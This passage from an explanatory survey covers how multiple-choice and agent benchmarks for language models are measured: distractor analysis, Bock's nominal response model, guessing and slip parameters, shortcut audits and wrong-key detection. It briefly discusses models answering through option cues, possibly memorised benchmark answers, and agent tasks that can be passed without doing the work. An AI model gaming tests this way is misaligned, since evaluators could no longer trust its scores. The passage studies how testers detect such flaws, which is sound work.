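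The baseline for agreement between models' wrong answers also depends on the item. If one distractor draws 85% of all errors, as on item 2, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer about 73% of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. Agreement above this baseline is better evidence that the two models have something in common.

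Models that are near-copies of each other make a consensus look larger than it is. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A tester should count such a pair as one model when deciding whether strong models converge.

Errors can also cluster on an option because of its letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) asked 24 fairly small models 500 MMLU questions, rotating the options through all four positions. With the options in their original order, Llama-3.2-1B answered A 81% of the time, and Ali estimated that 90% of its guesses were A. This bias could pass for knowledge on questions whose correct answer was A, but rotating the options exposed it. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the 24 models' right and wrong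 answers depended on the letter and barely on the question. Most of that pattern disappeared when Ali removed Llama-3.2-1B.

Someone eventually has to read the suspicious items. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, shorten the list by replacing every distractor with the name of a city. The key should then be obvious, so they flag any item that models still get wrong. On MMLU, their flags agree somewhat with experts' error annotations. But this check can easily miss a wrong key. If the key to the cannon item were "To keep the iron cold", a model would still choose it over Paris, Lima and Oslo, because the true answer would have been replaced along with the other distractors.

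Song and Park also measured how evenly each model divided its remaining probability among the options it didn't choose. An uneven division might suggest that an item has only one serious distractor. On individual items, however, one model's results were almost unrelated to another's, so a single model's result is a poor guide to an item's quality. Song and Park therefore used the measure only to describe whole benchmarks.

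### Bock's nominal response model

Splitting models into a weaker and a stronger half is crude. In 1972, the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock replaced the groups with a continuous ability scale, θ, and gave each option *k* two numbers. The intercept, c_k, is the option's general attractiveness. The slope, a_k, is how much its attractiveness rises or falls with ability. The probability that a test-taker chooses the option is

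P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ exp(a_j θ + c_j)

where the sum covers all the item's options. This calculation, known as a *softmax*, turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Take an item with these invented values:

| Option | Slope | Intercept | Chosen at θ = −2 | At θ = 0 | At θ = 2 | At θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 44% | 55% | 26% | 5% |
| B (key) | 1 | 0 | 2% | 20% | 70% | 95% |
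| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 27% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 27% | 12% | 2% | 0% |

Option A is most popular among test-takers in the middle of the ability scale. They know enough to reject C and D but not enough to see what is wrong with A, so choosing A is a sign of partial knowledge. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) points out that a very able test-taker will choose the option with the largest slope. If the answer key marks a different option as correct, the tester should check the key.

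Slopes can also be used to rank the wrong answers. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (2024) describes doing this for a physics test with 361 options. Each option has two parameters, and the study required at least ten completed tests per parameter, or 7,220 in total. AI testers rarely have even a few hundred models to test.

Bock's model also handles guessing poorly. In the table, the chance of choosing B falls to 2% at low ability and approaches zero as ability drops further, although a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod and Kim, 2026) explains that the later multiple-choice model fixes this by giving each option a minimum share that doesn't depend on ability. These shares describe how people choose when they know nothing. They can be unequal, so the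 model allows for a default answer, but the default is the same for everyone who takes the item.

### A version for language models

In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended Bock's model to allow for differences in language models' defaults. They fitted it to 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They recorded the probability that each language model gave to every option, which provides more information than a single choice and partly makes up for the small number of test-takers.

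Their version adds three things to the slopes and intercepts. Sharpness, s, describes how strongly a model commits to its preferred option, since two models can rank the options identically while one gives its favourite 90% and the other 50%. A position preference, δ_k, raises or lowers the score of whatever appears in position *k*. Together these give each option the score

u_k = s(a_k θ + c_k + δ_k)

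The third addition is a *fallback*, a set of scores ρ_k for the positions a model prefers when an item is too hard for it. A gate, G, controls how much the fallback counts:

G = σ[w₀ − κ(θ − b)]

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, calculated from its slopes and intercepts, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants w₀ and κ are the same for every model and item. G rises towards 1 as difficulty rises relative to ability. The softmax uses the blended scores (1 − G)u_k + Gρ_k.

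Suppose a model has a strong fallback preference for C but would otherwise choose among the options as in the θ = 0 column above. With G at 0.2, it picks A 41% of the time and C 28%. With G at 0.8 and everything else unchanged, it picks C 88% of the time.

The formula blends the scores before turning them into probabilities, so G is not the share of tries on which the model guesses, and one minus G does not estimate the evidence-use rate. The fallback also covers only positions, and the formula has no term for length. If most models picked the longest option when stuck, the longest options would look generally attractive, and this default would appear to be a property of the items.

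Fei and colleagues tested the model by hiding a fifth of the model–item pairs at a time and predicting the results. It correctly predicted whether an answer would be right in 83.95% of cases, compared with 82.32% for the best model that used only right and wrong answers. Removing the fallback lowered accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, to 83.80%. Removing only sharpness or only position preference lowered it by a similarly small amount, but removing all three lowered it to 81.61%. Evidently, when one addition is removed, the others make up for much of the loss, which is unsurprising when position preference and fallback both describe a tendency to choose certain positions. These data therefore give little reason to model the fallback separately, though they don't show that models have no fallback.

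### How much the errors reveal

The study's main result concerns *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a response pins down ability. Formally, it is the average squared rate at which the log probability of the response changes with ability:

I(θ) = E[(∂ ln P / ∂θ)²]

Fei and colleagues calculated that knowing which distractor a model chose adds 101% to the information in knowing whether it was right. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. On average, 100 items scored by option would therefore measure ability about as precisely as 200 scored right or wrong.

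Most of the gain should come from items that are hard for the model. In the invented item above, the choice of distractor adds 20% to the information at θ = 0 and 173% at θ = −2. Very weak models nearly always get the item wrong, so correctness barely distinguishes them, but the weakest are more likely to choose C or D than A. The 101% figure comes from the fitted formula, so it depends on the formula being roughly right.

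A second test relied less on the formula. The researchers fitted the items' parameters on some models, then estimated the ability of others from their wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from the full data, where 1 means identical order. Using only whether each answer was right or wrong gave 0.979. A model's errors also show which items it failed, so its choice of distractors may explain only part of the 0.943. Still, a correlation this high would be unlikely if the errors were mostly uniform random guesses.

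This counts against the classical correction's assumption of uniform guesses, but it doesn't show what assumption should replace it. Weaker models could prefer a distractor because of partial knowledge, a shared misconception or a superficial cue, and all three would produce the same slope. To find out which it is, the tester has to change the option and see whether the models' choices change.

### Models that reason first

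Fei and colleagues turned reasoning off and recorded the probability of each option letter as the first *token* (the unit of text a model produces) of the answer. This gives a probability for every option in one run, but most leading models now reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes its letter, the reasoning has usually determined the choice, so the letter probabilities are a poor measure of which distractors it came close to choosing.

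A tester could instead run a reasoning model many times and count its choices. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses five runs per question. That is enough to study agreement between models, but a distractor that a model picks 10% of the time has a 59% chance of never appearing in five runs. Estimating Bock's parameters this way for thousands of items would be expensive.

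Reasoning doesn't remove the influence of the options. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes how older models chose correct options after faulty reasoning. Some calculated a slightly wrong number and picked the nearest option. Others benefited when the correct option was "something else", because a wrong result that matched none of the listed numbers also led them to choose it. This accounted for about 11% of the outputs in which GPT-4o made some error on a set of five-option questions.

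These successes depend on what the options contain, so a fallback based on option position would describe them poorly. We can't yet tell from the first-token results whether reasoning models' errors are as informative as the 101% figure suggests. Reasoning might remove preferences for particular letters and leave mostly shared misconceptions, which would make errors more informative. Or it might leave mostly slips, which could lead to any option that happens to match a miscalculation.

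### How options give answers away

Teachers have long lists of faults that help students answer without the relevant knowledge. Several concern the options:

| Cue | How a test-taker can use it |
|---|---|
| Length | The correct option is longer because the writer added qualifications |
| Shared elements | Two options mention snow, so the answer probably involves snow |
| Repeated words | One option repeats a word from the question |
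| Grammar | Only one option completes the sentence correctly |
| Absolute terms | Options with "always" or "never" are usually false |
| "All of the above" | Two true options are enough to choose it, and one false option is enough to reject it |

An option that stands out from the others can look right or wrong for that reason alone. The correct answer may stand out because the writer varied the distractors around one wrong idea, or a distractor may stand out because it came from another subject. A writer who tries to avoid a length cue by always making a distractor the longest option creates a new cue, because test-takers can learn never to pick the longest.

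Ordinary item statistics don't necessarily reveal these faults. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* analysed 691 items from a student question bank. Items discriminated better between strong and weak students when errors were spread more evenly over the distractors (a correlation of 0.47), but discrimination was almost unrelated to whether the correct option was unusual in length (−0.07). The second result is weak evidence that length cues are harmless, because the study counted unusually short answers together with unusually long ones. Also, if strong students are better at exploiting cues, an item can separate strong from weak students while testing the wrong skill.

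Some cues may be available to models but not to people. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, searched Wikipedia for passages related to a question's answer options, without using the question itself, and checked which option the passages resembled most. Always choosing that option beat chance by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points on four sets of questions with human-written distractors. When people saw the options alone, they generally didn't find the correct answers more recognisable than the distractors. A model trained on Wikipedia might have an advantage over a student here, though the study didn't test whether models use this cue.

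Model-written distractors can strengthen this cue or reverse it. On SciQ, a set of science questions where chance is 25%, choosing the most prevalent option scored 34% with the original distractors and 39% with distractors from the largest Qwen model. With distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 19%, so the most prevalent option was less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

### BenchMarker's audit of 12 benchmarks

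*BenchMarker*, the toolkit for finding flawed questions, uses language models as judges to check whether an item appears online, whether its options contain a shortcut, and whether it breaks any of 19 writing rules that researchers had earlier applied to nursing exams. The cues in the table above break some of these rules. Other rules cover clarity, such as requiring each item to state a complete question.

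BenchMarker's shortcut check is meant to distinguish using harmful cues in the options from working out the question. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess what the question was. A judge compares each guess with the real question. If a model chooses correctly but its guess doesn't match, BenchMarker reports a shortcut. If the guess matches, BenchMarker treats the success as legitimate, on the grounds that the model has effectively answered the original question.

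On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this lowered the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Other benchmarks had higher rates, including 12% for MMLU and 31% for HellaSwag, a commonsense test with machine-written options.

The 6% figure for TruthfulQA is probably too low, and the true rate could be well above it. A model that writes a matching question may not have worked out the question before it chose the answer. It could have picked the odd one out and then written a question to fit, which would often match the original because the correct option fits the original too. Mismatches can mislead in the other direction, when a model knows that the other options are false whatever the question. The check can't show how far above 6% the true rate is. To find out, a tester could rewrite the options to remove the suspected cue but keep their meaning, then see whether the models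 still choose correctly.

The judges are also imperfect. In the shortcut check, the best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed on 64%. For writing flaws, the best judge agreed on 82%, compared with 74% for one that never reported a flaw. The differences between benchmarks are more reliable than any single percentage.

Writing flaws were the most common problem. In education, an item that breaks two or more writing rules is considered unacceptable, and the researchers suspect that over 90% of items in seven of the 12 benchmarks do so. Every HellaSwag item they checked broke at least two. Benchmarks built from real exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowd workers or models, but more of their items were online.

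Badly written items mostly lowered models' scores. Averaged over the benchmarks, ten models scored 75% on items with two or more writing flaws and 84% on the others. Items with shortcuts were no easier, with models scoring 73% on them and 77% on the rest. That may be because BenchMarker reports a shortcut only when models fail to reconstruct the question, which could select for odd or unclear questions. Removing the shortcut items left the models' ranking unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing flaws moved some models by up to two places, more than random removal usually did.

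BenchMarker also found that repairs can create new faults. The model-written distractors in MMLU-Pro lowered scores, but the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero" and a model-written distractor is "does not change". Models that understand the question split between these two options, and those that choose the distractor lose a point. In a table of the options each model chose, this looks like a misconception that strong models share.

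A model that is told about an item's flaws doesn't reliably fix them. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to correct items from TruthfulQA and gave it a list of each item's writing flaws. Only 26% of the corrected versions had no flaws, and 56% had a new one.

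## Guessing and slip parameters in item response theory

Bock's formula describes which option a test-taker chooses. The more common forms of item response theory use only whether each answer was right, but they give every item its own guessing parameter and slip parameter. A tester with results from enough models can estimate both. It would then be easy to calculate how many of the correct answers were lucky if the parameters measured guessing and slips, but it is uncertain whether they do.

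### Building the curve one parameter at a time

The simplest formula gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% if its ability is one point higher and falls to 27% if it is one point lower.

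Some items separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) accounts for this by multiplying θ − b by the item's *discrimination*, *a*. A model whose ability is one point above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if *a* is 2, but a 62% chance if *a* is 0.5.

Under the 2PL, a weak enough model is almost always wrong, which is unrealistic if it can guess. The three-parameter version (3PL) adds a lower limit, the guessing parameter *c*. The four-parameter version (4PL) also adds an upper limit, *d*, because strong models sometimes slip. If *s* is the slip parameter, then d = 1 − s, and the full formula is

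P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

These letters are standard, but two had other meanings earlier. In the correction for guessing, *s* was the share of items solved, and in Bock's model, *c* was an intercept. The table shows an item with a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and a guessing parameter of 25%. The last column adds a slip parameter of 5%.

| Ability (θ) | 2PL | 3PL | 4PL |
|---|---|---|---|
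| −4 | 2% | 26% | 26% |
| −2 | 12% | 34% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 94% |

### Reading the curve as knowing or guessing

The names of the parameters come from a story about how test-takers answer. Write σ for the value of σ(a(θ − b)), and suppose that it is the probability that the model knows the answer. A model that knows the answer gives it unless it slips, so it is right with probability *d*. A model that doesn't know guesses, and is right with probability *c*. Adding the two routes to a correct answer gives

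P = σd + (1 − σ)c

which is the 4PL formula rearranged. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) defines *c* in this way, as the probability of a correct answer from someone who lacks the relevant knowledge.

The second term is the probability of being right by guessing, so the share of correct answers that are lucky is

c(1 − σ) / P

With *c* at 0.25 and no slips, a model that knows the answer half the time is right 62.5% of the time, and 20% of its correct answers are lucky. If it knows the answer only 10% of the time, 69% of its correct answers are lucky. The share of wrong answers that are slips is sσ/(1 − P). With the same *c* and a slip parameter of 5%, slips make up 38% of the errors of a model that knows 90% of the answers, and 87% of the errors of a model that knows 99%.

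If there are no slips, solving the formula for σ gives (P − c)/(1 − c). This is the general correction for guessing, with *c* in place of *g*, the success rate on unsolved items. Item response theory seems to improve on this older method because it estimates that success rate for each item instead of assuming it.

But the curve fits other explanations equally well. Suppose the curve gives each of 100 models a 62.5% chance of answering an item correctly. Perhaps 50 know the answer and the other 50 guess at random, with 12 or 13 getting it right by luck. Or perhaps all 100 have partial knowledge that makes each of them right 62.5% of the time. The two cases look the same in a table with one answer from each model, and only repeated runs would distinguish them. The 20% figure follows from assuming that models either know the answer or guess, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

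### Guessing without a skill

*Cognitive diagnosis*, a related branch of educational testing, builds the know-or-guess story into its models. It replaces the ability scale with a list of skills that each test-taker either has or lacks. In the best-known version, the DINA model (for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), the tester first lists the skills that each item requires. Let η be 1 if a test-taker has all of them and 0 otherwise. The probability of a correct answer is then

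P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

so it equals 1 − s for those who have every skill and *g* for everyone else. An item about the museum's drying rule might require applying a rule and understanding negation. A model with only one of these skills has the same chance as a model with neither.

If a share *π* of models has all the skills, the share of correct answers that are lucky is *g*(1 − *π*) / [(1 − *s*)*π* + *g*(1 − *π*)]. With *π* at 80%, *g* at 25% and *s* at 5%, this is about 6%.

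In the DINA model, "guessing" means success without the listed skills, so what counts as guessing depends on which skills the tester lists. If an AI model can also answer from what it has read about marine archaeology, and the tester hasn't listed that skill, its recall counts as guessing. So would a correct default answer, even though the AI model would give it on every try.

### What the guessing parameter can't distinguish

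The 3PL and 4PL give each item a guessing parameter, *c*, but have no such parameter for each model being tested. Suppose 100 very weak models answer a four-option item and 25 are right. They might all have guessed at random, or each might always choose the same letter, which happens to be correct for 25 of them. The estimate of *c* is 25% in both cases, but in the second no model guessed at random, and the same 25 would be right every time. The parameter therefore can't show whether a particular model guessed, or even whether any model did.

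A default that most models share will move *c* away from the chance rate. If weak models always pick the longest option, nearly all of them will get the original cannon item right, and its guessing parameter will be close to 1. On the reworded item, where a wrong option is longest, the parameter will be close to 0, even though the models' knowledge and habits are the same. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) describes a physics item with a guessing parameter of 0, probably because a strong distractor attracted the weaker students.

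A default can also be mistaken for ability. If the longest option is correct on 80 of 100 four-option items, a model that always picks it scores 80, while a model that works out 40 answers from the evidence and guesses at random on the rest scores about 55. Any of the formulas above will give the first model the higher ability estimate. If many models have this habit to different degrees, θ will partly measure the habit. A warning sign is low or negative discrimination on the 20 incongruent items, where the longest option is wrong, because the models with the highest estimates get them wrong.

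### A map of models and items

Real models can have defaults this strong. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. In one task, Web of Lies, every answer is "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Right when the key is "Yes" | Right when the key is "No" | Estimated evidence-use rate (u) |
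|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 0% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 0% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 83% |

The last column applies the formula for two-option items, u = A_c + A_i − 1, to the published counts. The items aren't matched pairs, so the figure for calme is rough. The other two models evidently gave the same answer to every item, and each scored about 50%.

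BgGPT beats Hebrew-Gemma on all the "Yes" items and loses on all the others. A single ability scale can't represent this pattern, because the more able model should be more likely to be right on every item, as long as discrimination is positive. Adding a guessing parameter doesn't help, since it applies equally to both models.

Luo and colleagues used a *latent space* model, which places AI models and test items as points on a two-dimensional map. The log odds of a correct answer are the AI model's overall performance plus the item's easiness, minus the distance between their points, so an AI model does better than its average on items close to it. They built the map without using the answer key, yet items with the same key ended up together. They scored this grouping on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that an item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task all share its key. The score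 was 0.96 for yes/no items, 0.89 for true/false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

This clustering doesn't prove that the models favour certain answers, because items with different keys may also differ in content. In a separate experiment with 18 models, the clustering was stronger when the researchers scored the probability of each option's letter instead of its text. But when they reassigned the letters, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time, so much of the pattern must come from something other than a preference for particular letters.

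The researchers then estimated how much each model gained or lost on each possible answer, and removed the average effect from its score. One Phi model and one DeepSeek model had answered almost the same number of items correctly (3,253 and 3,239). After the adjustment, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

These rank changes are less informative than they look. Raising a model's overall performance and lowering all its answer effects by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researchers separated the two by making each model's effects add up to zero across the 41 possible answers. Seventeen of those answers are numbers from a single counting task with 250 items, which gives that task far more influence on the adjusted score than its share of the benchmark. If the rule had weighted each answer by its number of items, the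 average effect would have been zero for every model and removing it would have changed no ranks. A similar adjustment in the smaller experiment also lowered the ranking's correlation with the one based on option text, from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 models. The map is therefore good for finding defaults but not yet suitable for subtracting them from scores.

### When the data can't determine c

Even if the know-or-guess story were true, the guessing parameter *c* would be difficult to estimate. It isn't always *identified*, which means that different sets of parameter values can sometimes predict exactly the same responses.

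Different guessing parameters can give the same probabilities of success. Suppose every item on a test has a discrimination of 1, and one item has a difficulty of 0 and a guessing parameter of 0.25. We can replace every model's ability θ with ln(e^θ + 0.25), lower the item's difficulty to ln(0.75), or about −0.29, and set its guessing parameter to zero without changing any model's chance of answering it correctly. A model with an ability of 0, for example, moves to 0.22 and still has a 62.5% chance. A fifth of its correct answers to this item are lucky under the original parameters, but none are under the new ones. The other items' parameters must also change to keep their probabilities the same. An item with a difficulty of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, for example, would now have a guessing parameter of 0.17.

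*On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2015) went further, presenting a theorem that the 3PL's item parameters are never identified when each test-taker's ability is a separate unknown. The theorem is too strong, because the trade-off disappears if at least two items differ in discrimination and at least four test-takers differ in ability, as they do in almost any real test.

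That settles the matter only for a tester who knows the exact probability of every response. With real data, curves that are nearly the same cause almost as much trouble as curves that are identical. Here are two descriptions of an easy item, both with a discrimination of 1.5:

| Ability (θ) | Difficulty −2, guessing parameter 25% | Difficulty −2.2, no guessing |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 29% | 6% |
| −2 | 63% | 57% |
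| −1 | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| 0 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

If every model has an ability above −1, no realistic amount of data will show which description is right. The tester needs a fair number of very weak models. With 12 models that know nothing, the standard error of a guessing parameter near 25% is about 12.5 percentage points, and with 100 it is still about 4. Only models far above a hard item's difficulty provide much information about its upper limit, and for the hardest items on a benchmark, such models may not exist yet.

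Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same model repeatedly can reduce the noise in its results but doesn't add new test-takers. Their method uses the 2PL and gets more information from each model by recording the probability it gives to the correct answer, where that probability is available.

The usual remedy is a *prior*, an assumption about plausible values that the estimate combines with the data. A prior for *c* might count as 20 imaginary guesses, five of them correct. If four very weak models then answer the item and three are right, the estimate is (5 + 3)/(20 + 4), or 33%, instead of 75%. The prior prevents absurd estimates, but if no very weak model answers the item, the estimate stays at 25%, and a reader might mistake this assumption for a finding. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling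 in R with brms and Stan* (2019) suggests avoiding the problem by designing items whose guessing probabilities the tester already knows.

### Four parameters from 12 models

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network called PSN-IRT to estimate all four parameters for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. It had results from only 12 models, so it estimated each item's four parameters from 12 right-or-wrong answers.

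The researchers suggest that items with unusually high guessing parameters may have appeared in the models' training data. Some may have, but luck would also produce many such items. The researchers chose four of the 12 models for being relatively weak. If those four guessed at random on every item in MMLU, a broad academic test with four options per item, at least three of them would be right on about 5% of the items, or roughly 700 of 14,042.

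The benchmark averages also don't match the rates expected from guessing. HumanEval, which asks for working computer programs, has a higher average guessing parameter than GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Yet a random guess has a 25% chance of being right on GPQA Diamond and practically none on HumanEval. This may be partly because HumanEval is much easier, and the lower limit of an easy item is hard to estimate. Leaked answers could also contribute.

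Zhou and colleagues checked their estimates by refitting the network on random subsets of the items. The new guessing parameters correlated with the originals at 0.83 to 0.88. This is weaker support than it seems, because the same 12 models supplied the answers each time. If a weak model guessed correctly on an item by luck, that guess was in both sets of data. A better check would use answers from different models.

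The extra parameters also added little predictive accuracy. PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80.0% of held-out results, compared with 79.7% for another neural network based on the one-parameter formula. PSN-IRT was more useful for choosing informative items. Among the stronger models, the ranking on 1,000 selected items had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human preferences, compared with 0.24 for the ranking on all items. That comparison covers only a handful of models, and the items were selected using the same models' answers.

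### Guessing parameters in translation

Larger panels of models give steadier estimates. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter formulas separately to each language version of two benchmarks. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages.

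They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the items are in the same order in every language and would average about 0.09 for 11 unrelated orderings. On MGSM, W was 0.52 for difficulty, 0.41 for guessing and 0.18 for discrimination. The MMLU results were similar, at 0.37 to 0.55 for guessing, depending on the subject, and 0.17 to 0.28 for discrimination.

Guessing parameters agree moderately across languages, while discrimination parameters barely agree. Noise isn't the main reason for the difference. When the researchers split the models into two halves and estimated the parameters separately for each half, the correlation between the halves was 0.71 for guessing and 0.62 for discrimination.

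This shows that *c* measures something real about an item, but probably not guessing. MGSM problems have no answer options, so a model can rarely guess the answer. Dhar and colleagues conclude that some items have a minimum success rate that persists when the items are translated. Weak models might get those items right because the items are familiar, or because a crude method happens to give the correct number. In either case, weak models could succeed on these items as repeatably as a strong model does.

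Shortening the benchmark worked less well with the extra parameters. The researchers kept the half of the MMLU items that were most informative under each formula, then checked whether those items ranked new models in the same order as the full set. The median correlation was 1.00 with the one-parameter formula and 0.69 with the 3PL, about the same as with items chosen at random. They also say that testing the guessing parameters of individual items would take many more responses than their 100 or so models provided. All their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger models might produce different estimates.

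Other comparisons are mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that the 3PL consistently beat the 2PL on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but not consistently on other benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that guessing and slip parameters barely improved the fit on safety benchmarks. The extended version of Bock's model, which gives each language model its own position preferences, is closer to what is needed to tell whether a success was lucky.

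### Low upper limits mostly mark wrong keys

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that upper limits below 1 had a main explanation other than slips. If slips were the main reason, items with low limits would be those on which even strong models often slip. The study fitted the 4PL to the results of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items required a correct answer, and others required choosing the best of several replies. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which stronger models tended to do better, then held those abilities fixed and estimated the four parameters separately for each item.

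Of the 200 items with the lowest upper limits, 87% had a wrong key. Land and Bikel then improved on this by fitting each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. As their ability rises, models become more likely to match the key in the first fit and less likely in the second. The better the second fit was compared with the first, the more suspicious the item. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, excluding those on which either answer was defensible. The errors came from sources including mechanical labelling rules and older datasets. For example, one key marked as correct the claim that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

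The 95% depends on GPT-5.4, which judged whether each key was wrong after reading strong models' arguments for and against it. This check is not independent, because the method also looks for items on which strong models disagree with the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models made almost no difference, but all the strong models could share a mistake. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key too readily.

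GPQA Diamond shows how the method can go wrong. Experts wrote and checked its questions, so Land and Bikel assumed that its answer keys were right, but the method still flagged 6 of the 165 questions. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on a plausible distractor. A wrong key produces the same pattern, and Land and Bikel say that the responses alone can't show whether the key is wrong or the distractor is misleading the stronger models.

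Ordinary slips are too rare for this method to measure well. If 30 strong models each answer an item once, with a 3% chance of slipping, there is a 40% chance that none of them slips, and the best estimate of *d* is then 1. Almost two-thirds of the items in the study had an estimated upper limit above 0.999, which is compatible with a good deal of slipping. Running a model repeatedly on items it can answer measures slips much better and gives a separate rate for each model.

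The guessing parameter, *c*, was useful here, though not as a measure of guessing. Fixing it at the chance rate hurt the detection of wrong answer keys more than any other restriction Land and Bikel tested. When the curve falls with ability, *c* is the height at which it starts, and weak models may score above or below chance there if an option attracts them.

Items with wrong keys can also expose a model whose answers are suspect. A model that matches a wrong key can't have used the intended evidence correctly. One reward model (a model that scores other models' replies), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have learned the benchmark's answers during training, or absorbed the same flawed rules that produced the keys. Land and Bikel had no access to its training data and treat the result as a reason to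 investigate.

### Putting the parameters to use

Screening items is the best-supported use of *c* and *d*. A low *d* suggests a wrong or ambiguous key, a *c* well below chance suggests a strong distractor, and a *c* well above chance suggests a shared default, leaked answers or poor estimation. Screening for wrong keys doesn't need a very large panel of models. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 29 and then to 7, the share of wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 90% and then to 71%.

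The parameters can also make ability estimates less sensitive to surprising results. Suppose a weak model has a σ of 10% on a hard item but gets it right. The slope of the log probability measures how strongly this success raises the model's estimated ability. With a discrimination of 1, the slope is 0.90 under the 2PL and 0.21 under a 3PL with *c* at 0.25, so the 3PL gives the success less than a quarter of the weight. Similarly, a slip parameter of 5% cuts the penalty for a strong model's error on a very easy item to about a sixth. Discounting surprising results is sensible on average but may be unfair to a particular model, because the discount is the same whether the model guessed, used a default or solved the problem.

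To estimate how often one model used the evidence, the tester has to replace the population's guessing parameter with a measurement of that model, such as its success rate in a blind run or its results on matched pairs. In the DINA model, using the evidence is then the single skill. The guessing parameters for the two versions of a two-option pair are *b* and 1 − *b*, where *b* is again the strength of the tested model's default.

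The earlier formula for *u* left out slips. If the model still answers wrongly on a share *s* of the items where it uses the evidence, its two accuracies become

A_c = u(1 − s) + (1 − u)b

A_i = u(1 − s) + (1 − u)(1 − b)

Adding them and solving for *u* gives

u = (A_c + A_i − 1) / (1 − 2s)

so the formula without slips is slightly too low. To estimate *s*, the tester can run control items in which the evidence settles the answer so plainly that a failure to use it is unlikely. In the study of conflicting reports by Zhang and colleagues, models were right at least 96.8% of the time when a trusted record settled the question, which suggests a slip rate of about 3% at most. For the earlier model with accuracies of 95% and 45%, allowing for slips at that rate would raise the evidence-use rate from 40% to about 43%.

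## Agent tasks that can be passed without doing the work

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a company's database. The result is often a changed file or record rather than a multiple-choice answer, so testers compare the final state of the system with the expected one, run tests on the agent's code, or ask a person or another model to judge the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) classified the scorers of nine benchmarks and found that six mainly check outcomes, such as a final state or a test result. Outcome checks are hard to pass with output that merely looks right, but they don't measure how the agent reached the outcome.

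### When doing nothing gives the expected result

τ-bench tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows written company rules, and can look up and change records in a database. The scorer then compares the database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

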